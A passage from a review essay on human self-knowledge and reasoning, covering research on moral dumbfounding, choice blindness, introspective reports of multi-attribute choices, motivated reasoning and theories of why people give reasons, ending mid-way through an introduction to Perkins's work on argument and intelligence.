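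Here the students formed their new opinion by listening to arguments, and it may have been better founded than the old one, but they were wrong about its history. If asked why they opposed bussing, they might have given good reasons while falsely believing that they had held those reasons all along.

### The prevailing view by 2012

By 2012 many psychologists and philosophers believed that people have little reliable knowledge of why they judge and choose as they do. They thought that a quick and largely unconscious process produces most judgements and choices, and that people usually invent their reasons afterwards. On this view post-hoc rationalisation was a normal feature of the mind, and there was little cause to expect intelligent or educated people to escape it. The founding experiments had hardly tested that expectation, because most participants were university students or passers-by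 and the experimenters had not set out to compare able reasoners with others. Later tests of dumbfounding, choice blindness and introspection have changed how far researchers can rely on this view, as have new readings of the old experiments. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), for example, disputes the usual interpretation of the stocking study.

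## Invented reasons re-examined, 2015 to 2025

### Doubts about moral dumbfounding

At the end of Haidt's interviews, 68% of the students still condemned Julie and Mark, although the interviewer had answered their reasons by pointing out that nobody in the story came to harm. This could persuade only students who believed the story. Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, asked 24 undergraduates to rate how believable the story's assurances were, from 0 to 100. The students believed that the pair would keep their secret (83 on average), but not that the relationship would stay unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the two of them or people close to them (20). Every student rated at least one assurance below 40.

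Royzman and his colleagues then interviewed 28 other students one at a time, following Haidt's procedure closely. Twenty-one thought the act was wrong, and picked their reasons from a printed list of harms or added their own. The interviewer replied that the pair had taken every precaution and that no harm had occurred or would occur. Nobody changed their verdict, but the average number of listed reasons fell from two to 0.3, and 15 of the 21 chose a statement that they had no strong reason and just felt the act was wrong. By Haidt's standards these 15 were dumbfounded. Yet at the end of the interview all 21 still said they could not believe that the act would have no bad consequences. When the interviewer pointed out the conflict, the students who had withdrawn their reasons agreed that they should not have. Most explained that they had felt pressed to, or had thought they were supposed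 to answer as if harm were impossible.

Many also withdrew reasons that the interviewer had not answered. Seventeen students had said that the act risked harm, or that incest is wrong regardless of its consequences, and 15 of them withdrew at least one of these reasons.

In *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019) tested whether thoughts of risk affect moral judgement. They showed 238 American adults two milder stories, one about first cousins who have sex and one about a woman who eats human flesh. The more likely people thought it was that harm could have followed, the more wrong they called the act, with correlations of 0.64 for the cousins and 0.42 for the cannibal. Causation could run the other way, since people who find an act repellent may then assume it is dangerous. In a second sample, condemnation of the cousins correlated more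 strongly with disgust (0.80) than with perceived risk (0.61). But in a later experiment, drawing people's attention to harms that might have happened made their judgements harsher, which is better evidence that risk was among their reasons.

In their last study, Royzman and colleagues tried to count the people who really had no reason for condemning Julie and Mark. Over several weeks they asked 53 students what they thought of the pair, whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even when nobody suffers. Only 14 students both believed the act was harmless and held that harmless acts are acceptable. Four of the 14 had still condemned the pair. When an interviewer showed these four their inconsistent answers, one withdrew her condemnation, one gave up the principle, and one said he had only meant that society disapproves. That left one person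 in 53, a rate the researchers could not distinguish statistically from zero.

This figure makes dumbfounding look rarer than the evidence warrants. Only 14 of the 53 students could have counted as dumbfounded, because the other 39 had a reason available. Four of those 14 condemned the act at first and one did so to the end, but 14 people are too few to establish a rate.

In *Reasons or Rationalisations*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues made two further objections. First, Royzman blamed dumbfounding on social pressure, but his interviewers had eliminated three of the four cases by confronting people with their inconsistencies, which is also social pressure. Second, agreeing with a reason does not show that a judgement rests on it. In their example, Pat turns down a swim because getting changed and dried is too much effort. His friend then remembers that a surfing competition will have filled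 the beach, and Pat says "Yeah exactly!", accepting the crowd as a reason though it played no part in his decision.

To allow for this, McHugh and his colleagues had 110 people write down their reasons as soon as they had read the story. After some counterarguments, participants chose between saying that nothing was wrong, that it was wrong but they could not think of a reason, and that it was wrong and they could give a reason. Twenty chose the second answer. Royzman's rule excludes everyone who agrees with a harm-based or norm-based reason, which left 14 people, none of them dumbfounded. McHugh's rule excludes only people who both agreed with such a reason and had written it down unprompted, which left 52 people, eight of them dumbfounded.

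McHugh's strongest evidence is that 12 of the 22 people who saw nothing wrong with the act had agreed with one of the reasons for condemning it. Agreement alone is therefore a poor guide to what drives a judgement. But McHugh's rule also counts people as having no reason if they doubt that the act was harmless but happen to write about something else. It probably sets aside too few people as a result, although Royzman's rule probably sets aside too many.

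All these participants came from Western countries or from samples with a good command of English. In *Just wrong?*, McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to 165 people in China, 181 in India and 264 recruited mainly from the Middle East and North Africa. They later removed 11 people from the third sample who came from Western countries or gave no country. In all three samples, some people said an act was wrong but that they could not think of a reason. Of those who read the story of Julie and Mark, 17% of the Chinese participants and 18% of the Indian participants gave this answer. So did 38% of the larger group of Chinese participants who read the cannibal story.

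These were convenience samples, made up largely of students and young adults. McHugh and his colleagues also counted everyone who said that an act was wrong but that they had no reason, including people who doubted that the act was harmless, so the survey does not meet Royzman's objection. The most interesting result came from a story with no taboo in it, about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Among the Indian participants, 26% gave this answer, more than gave it about incest. There is an obvious reason not to push a man to his death, so if a quarter of these participants could not state one when asked, the answer may often reflect difficulty in putting a reason into words rather than the lack of one.

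Some people do keep a moral judgement while admitting that they cannot defend it, even without an interviewer pressing them. But Haidt's larger conclusion has lost most of its support. His interviewers stopped students from stating their reasons, but the students still believed those reasons. Under Schwitzgebel and Ellis's Test A, a judgement is suspect if it would survive the loss of its justifications, and these students still had most of their justifications.

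### Noticing a swap and saying nothing

Choice-blindness experiments have a similar weakness, because the experimenters knew only what participants chose to say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 64 people do the task on a computer while a camera measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants chose between two pictures in each of 30 trials. In eight trials, the computer then showed the rejected picture for five seconds as if they had chosen it, and the experimenter asked them to explain the choice.

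The first experiment used colour photographs, and the second used black-and-white faces like those in the original Swedish study. After each experiment, the researchers explained the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

| | Photographs (41 people) | Faces (23 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Swaps picked out afterwards | 84% | 43% |
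| Unreported swaps picked out afterwards | 83% | 29% |
| Unswapped pairs wrongly picked out, per person | 0.7 | 1.9 |

When the choices were between photographs, participants had evidently noticed most of the swaps they did not mention. Ten people never mentioned a swap while explaining their choices. Nine of them said afterwards that they had thought the swaps were part of the experiment, and eight said they had made up reasons for whichever picture they were shown. One person was visibly startled by the first two swaps, said "Huh? I did not choose that", and then gave reasons for choosing it. People who do this are not confabulating, because they know their explanation is false. An experimenter who went only by the explanations would have concluded that all ten had missed the swaps.

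The pupil measurements also suggest that people noticed swaps they did not report. Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, even when participants reported nothing. Grassi and his colleagues call their evidence of hidden noticing "conclusive", but the pupil measurements alone cannot establish it, because pupils might also respond to a mismatch the person is unaware of. The most useful comparison would be with swaps that people neither reported nor recognised later. In the photograph experiment, the researchers could form this group only after the fact, and it contained 16 trials from 11 people, too few to tell whether pupils reacted as they did to noticed swaps or hardly reacted at all. In the experiment with faces, pupils widened on such trials too, which is consistent with both hidden noticing and a response without awareness.

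Participants also took the memory test after learning about the trick, so they could have worked out some answers instead of remembering them. Another result avoids both problems. Before explaining anything, the researchers asked the 41 people in the photograph experiment whether they had noticed anything special, and 30 mentioned the swaps.

Grassi and his colleagues combine the two experiments and estimate that participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they did not report. This average depends heavily on the choice of pictures, because the estimate was 83% for photographs and 29% for faces. Strangers' faces are hard to remember, so many of the people who accepted the wrong face in the earlier studies may really have missed the swap. The card trick in those studies also gave participants who half-noticed a swap good reason to doubt their memory.

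In a much larger study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) surveyed Argentines about their political opinions just before the 2015 presidential election. In the online version, 2,472 people completed the survey, and the researchers moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the scale. Participants let 55% of the altered answers stand, but they were less confident in these than in unaltered ones, as though they sensed something was wrong.

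The large sample makes the 55% precise, but the figure does not measure how many people failed to notice the swaps. The researchers counted a swap as noticed only if the participant wanted to change the answer, so they counted someone who noticed but did not mind as deceived. They also placed each altered answer only a little past the midpoint. A person who had barely agreed with a statement now appeared to disagree slightly, and may have found that answer just as acceptable. In a smaller face-to-face version with 56 people, those who spotted a discrepancy thought they had made a mistake, and none suspected a trick. People with strong opinions noticed more often. Although the researchers told participants that their answers favoured the candidate they opposed, nobody in the face-to-face group who had a preferred candidate switched. Online, 5% changed their voting intention, compared with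 3.9% of people whose answers had not been altered, a difference that could be due to chance.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, investigated when people accept a false account of their own choice. Thirty participants watched a face and a spiral superimposed on each other and freely chose one to concentrate on. The two images pulsed in alternation so that a computer could use signals from scalp electrodes to infer which one a participant was attending to. The screen then displayed the image the participant had supposedly chosen, which was the computer's best guess on three quarters of the trials and the opposite image on the rest. Participants then reported which image they had chosen and how sure they were.

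Participants' reports matched the brain recording 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% of the time after false feedback. The researchers had decided in advance which trials would get false feedback, so the difference must come from the feedback. Participants followed false feedback more often when the brain signal was weak and variable than when it clearly and steadily favoured one image. This suggests that people combine what they remember of a choice with what they are told about it, and rely on what they are told when the memory is faint.

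The title refers to a more surprising result. Confident reports were more accurate than hesitant ones after true feedback (80% against 58%) but less accurate after false feedback (46% against 66%), so people seemed surest when they were wrong. Recording errors may explain part of this. When the researchers told participants which image to watch, the computer identified it correctly only 78% of the time. If it did no better in the main experiment, about a fifth of the "false" feedback was true, and participants who confidently agreed with it were right but were counted as confabulating. Rebouillat and his colleagues found that the signal was no weaker on practice trials that the computer had misread, which is evidence against one version of this explanation but does not rule it out. Participants also knew that feedback could mislead them. They never had to give a reason, so the experiment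 tested what people believe they chose but not how they explain it.

### Measuring what people know about their choices

In most of these experiments, the researchers tried to mislead people. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, instead studied how well people can describe ordinary choices that nobody has interfered with. Each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or, in another study, between two films. A table described both options on nine attributes, such as a home's size, kitchen and nearby traffic. Participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The researchers told them to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not tell them that they would have to describe it.

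On the standard model, a person gives each attribute a weight, multiplies each weight by how the home scores on that attribute, and adds up the results. With nine attributes:

value of a home = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

where each w is a weight and each a is a score between 0 and 1. She then chooses the home with the higher value. Suppose, to take invented figures and only three attributes, that someone gives size a weight of 0.6, kitchen quality 0.3 and traffic −0.4. Home A scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 on these, which gives 0.54 + 0.06 − 0.20 = 0.40. Home B scores 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives 0.30 + 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.50. She chooses B.

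People often simplify this calculation, which can change the answer. Someone who looks only at size would choose A. Others treat every attribute they care about as equally important, or note which home is better on each attribute but ignore by how much. There are three ways to weight attributes (by how much each matters, equally, or all on one) and two ways to compare homes (by how much one is better, or only by which is better), so there are six possible methods.

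For each participant, Morris and his colleagues searched for the weights and the method that best accounted for the 100 choices. When they tested this procedure on simulated choosers with known weights and methods, it identified both correctly. Only about 40% of participants had used the full calculation. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone used it, so they could have marked people wrong for correctly describing a simpler method.

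Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and in which direction, and said whether they had used each shortcut. To measure how accurately people reported their weights, the researchers correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones and averaged the correlations.

| | Homes, first study | Homes, second study | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
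| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who described their method fully correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |
| Expected from guessing the method | 17% | 17% | 17% |

About half the participants in the studies of homes used just one attribute, and they only had to name it to get a nearly perfect score. They do not account for the overall result, because participants who combined several attributes were almost as accurate (second row). The correlations also remained fairly high (0.71, 0.80 and 0.42) when the researchers counted only each person's three most important attributes, so ignored attributes do not explain the result either.

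People knew much less about their method of comparing options. They did two to three times better than chance at describing it, but more than half still got some part of it wrong. This gap is not surprising, since a person choosing a home may think about its size and kitchen without ever thinking about whether she is comparing homes by degree.

### Paid observers and expert forecasts

People can report their reasons accurately without introspection. A participant who has just picked the larger home 90 times can infer that she cares about size, as anyone watching her could. Morris and his colleagues therefore used a stricter version of Nisbett and Wilson's observer test. They showed each new participant all the choices made by one person from the earlier studies, and asked for the weights and method behind those choices. They paid these observers, but not the original choosers, for accuracy,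 so any difference in motivation should have favoured the observers.

The observers did fairly well, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The people who had made the choices did better, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. They were also a quarter to a third more likely to describe the method correctly. Both groups had seen the same choices and belonged to the same culture, so the choosers must have known something that an observer could not see.

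The choosers' knowledge may not have come from introspection. A person might remember hating a small flat years ago, or know that she is the sort of person who needs a big kitchen. If so, people who had often rented homes should have given better reports than people who had not, but experience made no difference. Observers who resembled the chooser in characteristics such as age and background should also have guessed better, but they did not. Morris and his colleagues accept that these checks do not rule the explanation out.

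In the older experiment with Nancy Bellows, by contrast, observers matched the readers. That study compared averages, which can hide individuals who are right about themselves, while Morris and his colleagues compared each person's report with her own pattern of choices. Morris's observers also had far more information than Bellows's, who had not seen the applicant's file, so the choosers' advantage over them is more impressive.

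The results surprised specialists. The researchers described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the average correlation for weights. Their predictions averaged 0.44, but the true figures were 0.80 and 0.86. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody went higher. Senior academics were the least accurate, averaging 0.32. The same experts predicted almost exactly how many people would describe their method correctly (36%), so general pessimism about self-knowledge does not explain their error. They underestimated how well people know what they care about, perhaps because the field had spent decades discussing experiments in which people lacked this knowledge.

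Participants' accuracy in saying how they had chosen ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and his colleagues also gave them a test of reasoning ability and several questionnaires, including one on how much insight people thought they had into themselves. Neither reasoning ability nor any questionnaire score predicted accuracy once the researchers had allowed for the number of comparisons. However, each person's accuracy was measured by a correlation based on nine attributes. This measure is noisy and could hide a modest advantage for able reasoners. Participants also had nothing to gain from misdescribing their taste in kitchens, so the result does not show how reasoning ability affects people's explanations when they want a particular answer.

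### Causes people can and cannot report

Nisbett and Wilson could accept most of this. The attributes in Morris's table were visible, participants knew they were supposed to use them, and the experimenters had told them to attend to how they chose. But the shoppers in the stocking study had no reason to think about where each pair lay on the table. Ericsson and Simon's model predicts this division between attended and unattended information.

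Morris's experiment could not have detected an influence like position, because the researchers shuffled the order of the attributes and of the two homes on every trial to keep order from distorting the fitted weights. A participant could have slightly preferred whatever appeared on the right, been entirely unaware of it, and still received a perfect score. Morris and his colleagues suggest a direct test: use a subtle visual cue known to change how people choose, and see whether participants can report the change. Accurate reports would be hard to explain without introspection, because participants would have no theory of what the cue does.

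*Telling Just What We Know* goes further and argues that the stocking study never tested introspection. On this view, introspection is directed at the process of deciding, such as comparing the pairs and settling on one. The position of the stockings caused that process but was not part of it, so a shopper who denied its influence made no mistake about what went on in her mind. This argument develops Smith and Miller's complaint that a shopper who had seen one table once could not have learned how position affects choices. The paper also argues that psychologists have confused introspection with reasoning about one's behaviour or thinking back on it.

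The distinction is sound, and it explains how the shoppers and Morris's participants can both be typical. But it defends introspection by narrowing what introspection is expected to explain. A shopper who cites the sheerness of the last pair may be describing her decision correctly, but anyone deciding whether to trust her judgement of stockings also needs to know about the pair's position.

The same limit applies to the weights that people report so well. In the experiment on college applications by Hodson, Dovidio and Gaertner, prejudiced participants gave more weight to whichever qualification was weaker for the Black applicant. One of them could have accurately told the experimenters that school records counted heavily in her decision. Her answer would count as self-knowledge on an observer test like Morris's, although she might not know that the applicant's race had affected the weight.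 Morris and colleagues expect choices about other people to be harder to report than choices about homes, because people may prefer not to find out about their own biases, or may know about them and keep quiet.

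## Motivated reasoning and what giving reasons is for, 1979 to 2020

Psychologists who research motivated reasoning study whether people's wishes influence how they weigh evidence. This work has also led psychologists to ask why people give reasons at all, if they so often look for them after making up their minds.

### The death-penalty experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, gave 48 Stanford undergraduates two invented studies of whether the death penalty deters murder. Half the students supported the penalty and half opposed it. One study found that the penalty deterred murder, and the other found that it did not. One method compared neighbouring states with and without the penalty, and the other followed murder rates over time. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so that neither side had the better method overall.

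Each student first saw a study's result on a card and said how much it had changed her views. She then read about the study's methods, critics' objections and the researchers' replies, and rated the study's quality. Guess and Coppock (2020) reprint the average ratings, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
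| How well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| How convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 |
| How convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 |

Each side thought the study it agreed with was better. Supporters also said the two studies together had moved them 1.5 points further in favour of the penalty, and opponents said the studies had moved them 1.7 points further against it. Lord and his colleagues concluded that mixed evidence can push opposing groups further apart, which psychologists call attitude polarisation.

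The finding about ratings has held up better than the finding about polarisation. When Guess and Coppock repeated the experiment online in 2014, their 118 participants showed almost the same gaps in ratings and reported larger shifts in opinion. But people are poor at recalling their earlier opinions, as Goethals and Reckman's bussing study had shown with students. Researchers who measured opinions before and after, instead of asking people how they had changed, seldom found polarisation. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that it was real but infrequent. Guess and Coppock also gave randomly chosen groups different mixtures of evidence for and against deterrence, and found that both supporters and opponents moved towards the evidence they received, so people can apparently rate an unwelcome study as poor and still be swayed by it.

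### How a preference steers reasoning

Students in the 1979 experiment at first shifted towards results they disliked. When they had seen only the result card, opponents moved 0.4 points in favour of the death penalty after the study that found deterrence, and supporters moved 0.7 points against it after the study that did not. After reading the criticisms, however, each side reported that the unwelcome study had strengthened its original view. Ziva Kunda, in *The case for motivated reasoning*, took this as a sign that people believe unwelcome evidence unless they can refute it.

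Kunda distinguished directional goals, which are wishes to reach a particular conclusion, from accuracy goals, which are wishes to be right. She argued that a directional goal influences which memories and rules of inference come to mind. A student who wants to believe she will do well at university may recall her past successes more readily than her failures, and work out a theory of why someone with her personality tends to succeed. Each memory may be accurate and the theory may be sensible, but she doesn't notice that a different wish would have brought other memories to mind, and that she could perhaps have justified the opposite conclusion.

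A directional goal can even lead someone to a better method. In an experiment that Kunda reviews, participants read that a witness had identified the car in a hit-and-run accident as a green cab. They learned how reliable the witness was and how common green cabs were. People usually ignore how common the cabs are, but it matters because a witness who says "green" is more likely to be mistaken where green cabs are rare. Participants who had to answer as the green-cab company's lawyer did use this information. Kunda pointed out that the experiment could not show whether they had looked only for a rule that helped their side or had simply thought harder.

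Accuracy goals usually reduce bias. People who expected to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. This suggests that expecting to justify themselves changed how they took in the evidence, not just how cautiously they answered. But wanting to be right doesn't help people who lack a better method, and it can make their judgements worse. In one study, people who expected to justify their predictions about someone gave more weight to irrelevant details about that person.

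### Arguing against the other side

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested similar ideas in two experiments with 262 students at Stony Brook University. The arguments they used, about gun control and affirmative action, came from campaign groups and political parties. Students rated four arguments on each side of an issue after repeated instructions to put their feelings aside and be objective.

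Students with strong views, and those who knew most about politics, generally rated the arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent about four to seven seconds longer on each opposing argument, an increase of 25% to 50%. In the second experiment, students listed their thoughts about some of the arguments. They had more thoughts about opposing arguments, and nearly all of these were critical. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, had already found that people spend longer examining arguments against their beliefs and try harder to refute them.

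In another task, students could open eight of 16 hidden arguments, each labelled with its source. The researchers asked them to be even-handed, because they would have to explain the issue to other students. Politically knowledgeable students still chose arguments from their own side 70% to 75% of the time. Those who opposed stricter gun control opened, on average, six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side. This is harder to defend as healthy scepticism, since they could not have found flaws in arguments they never read.

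Taber and Lodge had predicted that knowledgeable students would be more biased, because they knew more that they could use against opposing arguments. The results only partly support this. On affirmative action, ratings followed prior attitudes much more closely among the most knowledgeable third of students than among the least knowledgeable third. On gun control, the two groups were equally biased in the first experiment, and the difference between them was weak in the second. Each group contained only about 20 people. Taber and Lodge measured knowledge with a 17-question quiz that included items such as how many votes Congress needs to override a presidential veto, so the result concerns political knowledge, not reasoning ability.

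Taber and Lodge also found polarisation, and unlike Lord and his colleagues, they measured attitudes before and after the rating task. The most knowledgeable students' attitudes to affirmative action became 27% more extreme. However, no group answered the questions twice without reading arguments in between, so it is unclear how much of this change the arguments caused.

### The prior-belief objection

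People who want gun control usually also believe it works, so an argument against it conflicts with both a wish and a belief. Critics had used this point against earlier research on motivation in the 1970s, and it applies to most of these experiments. In one example Kunda discusses, students told they had an enzyme deficiency rated the test for it as less accurate than students told they did not. They may have wanted to be healthy, but they also had good reason to think they were, since most students are.

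As with the imaginary ice cream study, a result's plausibility rightly affects how people judge the research, so reasonable people can disagree about its quality. Suppose a study has a 70% chance of being sound and is otherwise worthless. A sound study reports the truth 90% of the time, and a worthless one 50% of the time. The study reports that a claim is false. Beforehand, Anna thought the claim was 90% likely to be true, and Ben thought it was 10% likely. Neither wants a particular answer to be right.

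For Anna, a sound study could report "false" in two ways. The claim could be true and the study mistaken (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09), or the claim could be false and the study correct (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09). Together these give 0.18, while a worthless study reports "false" with probability 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, she should now think the study sound with probability

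(0.7 × 0.18) / (0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.126 / 0.276 ≈ 0.46

For Ben, the chance that a sound study would report "false" is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so he should think it sound with probability

(0.7 × 0.82) / (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.574 / 0.724 ≈ 0.79

They agreed about the study's likely quality before they saw the result, and they now disagree by 33 percentage points without any motive.

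Their beliefs about the claim do not polarise, however. Anna's confidence in it falls from 90% to 72%, and Ben's from 10% to 3%. If a second, independent study of the same kind then reports that the claim is true, they return to 90% and 10%. Anna now gives the study that agreed with her a 76% chance of being sound and the other a 37% chance, and Ben gives the reverse. So two people with no stake in the matter would rate the studies much as the students did in 1979. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that even polarisation is consistent with unbiased evaluation.

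Anna's opinion of the study is only as reasonable as the 90% she started with. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, point out that people choose which sources to trust, so what they wish were true may have shaped their beliefs long before the experiment. They contrast the view that prior beliefs should count with the stricter view that people should judge a study's methods the same way whatever it found. The stricter view is right about anything the reader can see, such as the sample size, because a surprising result doesn't change it. But such a result can be a good reason to suspect hidden flaws.

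### Separating wishes from beliefs

To show that a motive has an effect, researchers need to compare people who want different things but believe the same things, or measure wishes and beliefs separately. Hutmacher and colleagues add that researchers should say what an unbiased answer would look like. This is difficult when participants rate the strength of an argument, because there is no correct rating.

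In 1987, Kunda had people read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the risk as serious. Men's consumption made no such difference, although men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine. Prior belief does not easily explain this pattern, unless the women who consumed a lot had learned something about caffeine that the men had not.

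Hutmacher and colleagues describe a study in which Celniker and Ditto (2024) asked people separately whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Participants then rated the methods of an invented study of the policy, some of them without knowing its result. Ratings made without the result give a baseline, because neither wishes nor beliefs about the policy can favour a result the reader has not seen. Both wishes and beliefs influenced people's judgements. But Hutmacher and colleagues acknowledge that separate questions do not fully disentangle the two, since people may believe a policy works because they want it to, or want it because they believe it works.

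Thaler (2024), in *The Fake News Effect*, avoided this problem with a design in which prior belief should make no difference. In the example above, someone who thought the claim 50% likely should still give the study a 0.7 chance of being sound, whatever it reports. Thaler's experiment puts people in this position. Suppose a person thinks a country's murder rate is equally likely to be above or below 5 per 100,000, and a source then tells her it is above. Because she thought both answers equally likely, the message gives her no reason to trust the source more or less. If she trusts it more when the message suits her politics, her prior belief about the murder rate can't be the reason.

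Thaler found politically motivated reasoning on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. The test depends on people stating their midpoint accurately, since someone who says 5 but expects a higher figure does have a reason to believe "higher". Even so, it provides much stronger evidence of motive than a difference in how people rate the same argument. It measures how much people trust a source, but not the reasons they would give for trusting it.

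### Reasoning as a tool for arguing

Reasoning readily defends what people already think, which is strange if its purpose is to help individuals find the truth. In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments. People depend on information from others, who may be mistaken or dishonest, so listeners can't accept everything on trust. A speaker can still persuade a doubtful listener by showing that a claim follows from things the listener already believes. This gives the speaker influence and the listener a way to check what she hears.

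Someone who wants to persuade others needs arguments for her own side, and she can usually leave the objections to them. Mercier and Sperber therefore expect people to be biased when they produce arguments but fairer when they evaluate other people's. In a group whose members disagree but want the right answer, this saves effort, because each person makes the case for one solution and the others look for its flaws. A person thinking alone has nobody else to find the flaws, and a group that already agrees has the same problem. Discussion in such a group tends to make everyone more certain.

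Their most striking evidence comes from Wason's card task. About 10% of people solve it alone, but in one study of people working in groups, about 80% reached the right answer. Transcripts show that most people gave up their first answer only once someone had convinced them it was wrong, rather than simply copying the cleverest member. In some group experiments on similar problems, nobody had the right answer at the start.

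Mercier and Sperber also describe a version of the card task in which the rule was a stereotype about a group. When the rule was an unflattering claim about the participants' own group, more than half chose the cards that could disprove it, compared with fewer than 20% in the other conditions. Many people who fail the ordinary task apparently can look for counterexamples but do so only when they dislike the conclusion.

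The success of groups on the card task may not extend to politics, because one member can demonstrate the right answer to a card problem but nobody can settle a dispute about the death penalty so quickly. The claim that people evaluate arguments fairly also seems to conflict with the ratings students gave in Lord's study and in Taber and Lodge's. Mercier and Sperber reply that people who already have an opinion respond to such a task by producing counterarguments, and the critical thoughts that Taber and Lodge collected support this. But the reply makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe almost any biased evaluation as producing arguments.

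Evans (2011), in *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing*, accepts that reasoning may have evolved for argument, but holds that people then came to use it to reflect and to weigh the consequences of decisions. If so, its origin does not determine how well a person can reason alone today.

### Rationalisation as a way of learning

Cushman begins with cases in which people change what they want to fit what they have done. In one experiment, researchers tricked people into thinking they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations, such as Thailand and Greece. Those who thought they had chosen Greece came to like it more. Psychologists usually attribute such changes to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs or desires. Cushman accepts that this discomfort exists but asks why it would have evolved. Someone who wants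 biscuits and believes they are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room by mistake, gains nothing by deciding that the biscuits must be in the living room.

He answers that many actions come from neither reasoning nor error. An infant who crawls to the edge of a drop pulls back by instinct, without any belief that heights are dangerous. If she then interprets her action as though she had a reason for it, she may conclude that heights are dangerous. That belief is not why she pulled back, but it is true, and she can use it in later decisions that the instinct does not cover. Natural selection had, in effect, built this information into the instinct, and habits can hold useful lessons in the same way.

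The holiday experiment is not an example of this benefit, because the participants had not really chosen and so had no instinct or habit to learn from. Cushman allows for such failures, since he claims only that rationalising is beneficial on average.

Tierney and Uhlmann, in *Quantifying the prevalence and adaptiveness of behavioral rationalizations*, reply that rationalising can also make prejudice seem like a principled position. They cite a study in which people with negative automatic associations with overweight people were more likely to favour higher insurance premiums for overweight employees, but defended the policy as cost-effective. Tierney and Uhlmann think these people would probably want to correct the bias if they knew about it, but that the justification makes it harder to notice.

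In another experiment, Uhlmann and colleagues varied whether the people sacrificed in a moral dilemma were Black or White Americans. The victims' race affected whether participants endorsed the general principle that the consequences justify such a sacrifice. Participants then applied the principle they had endorsed to a second dilemma, in which the victims were of the other race. The result supports one part of Cushman's account, because the justification did influence later reasoning. But the only information it passed on was the victims' race, which should not have affected the original judgement.

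Cushman's claim is about averages, so these cases do not refute it, but Cushman has not measured the average. Tierney and Uhlmann suggest testing whether people who rationalise more are happier, more influential or better at their jobs. The little evidence they cite is discouraging, because people who rationalised their hiring decisions discriminated more by gender, yet thought themselves more objective. Tierney and Uhlmann also doubt that people often revise their attitudes to fit their behaviour, because in studies that follow people over time, attitudes predict later behaviour far better than behaviour predicts later attitudes.

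### Predictions about able reasoners

In Kunda's account, reasoning ability has two opposite effects. If people can believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, those who are better at finding justifications should be able to believe more of what they want. But someone who understands statistics may also reject a weak justification that would satisfy others, and has better methods to use when she wants to be accurate. On this account, able people could therefore be more biased than others, mainly on questions where they care about the answer and the evidence leaves room for argument.

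Mercier and Sperber expect people of every level of intelligence to be biased. They accept Taber and Lodge's finding that knowledge can increase bias by supplying counterarguments. On their account, a more intelligent person should be harder to defeat in an argument, because she can find more support for her side, but quicker to recognise an opponent's good argument. If they are right, she has more to gain from talking to someone who disagrees with her than from thinking longer on her own.

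On Cushman's account, the value of a rationalisation depends on the behaviour it explains. An experienced doctor who acts on a sound hunch and then works out a reason for it may learn something true about the illness. A manager who does the same after a prejudiced hiring decision may acquire a false belief about what makes a good employee. Cushman makes no direct prediction about ability, but his account suggests that someone better at forming general principles would learn more from the sound hunch and would also apply the prejudice to more cases.

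## The claim that able reasoners are more biased, 1985 to 2017

The claim that able people are more biased grew out of several lines of research. Some studies found only that intelligent people give more arguments for their own side, and others found that they are no less biased than other people. The stronger claim, that ability increases bias, is based mainly on research into political disagreement, especially one experiment on numeracy.

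### More arguments for one's own side

In the early 1980s David Perkins, of the Harvard Graduate School of Education, compared how people at different stages of education reasoned about topical public issues. Each extra year of education added only about a tenth of an argument to their case. But people with higher IQs generally reasoned better, and Perkins wanted to know what they did differently.

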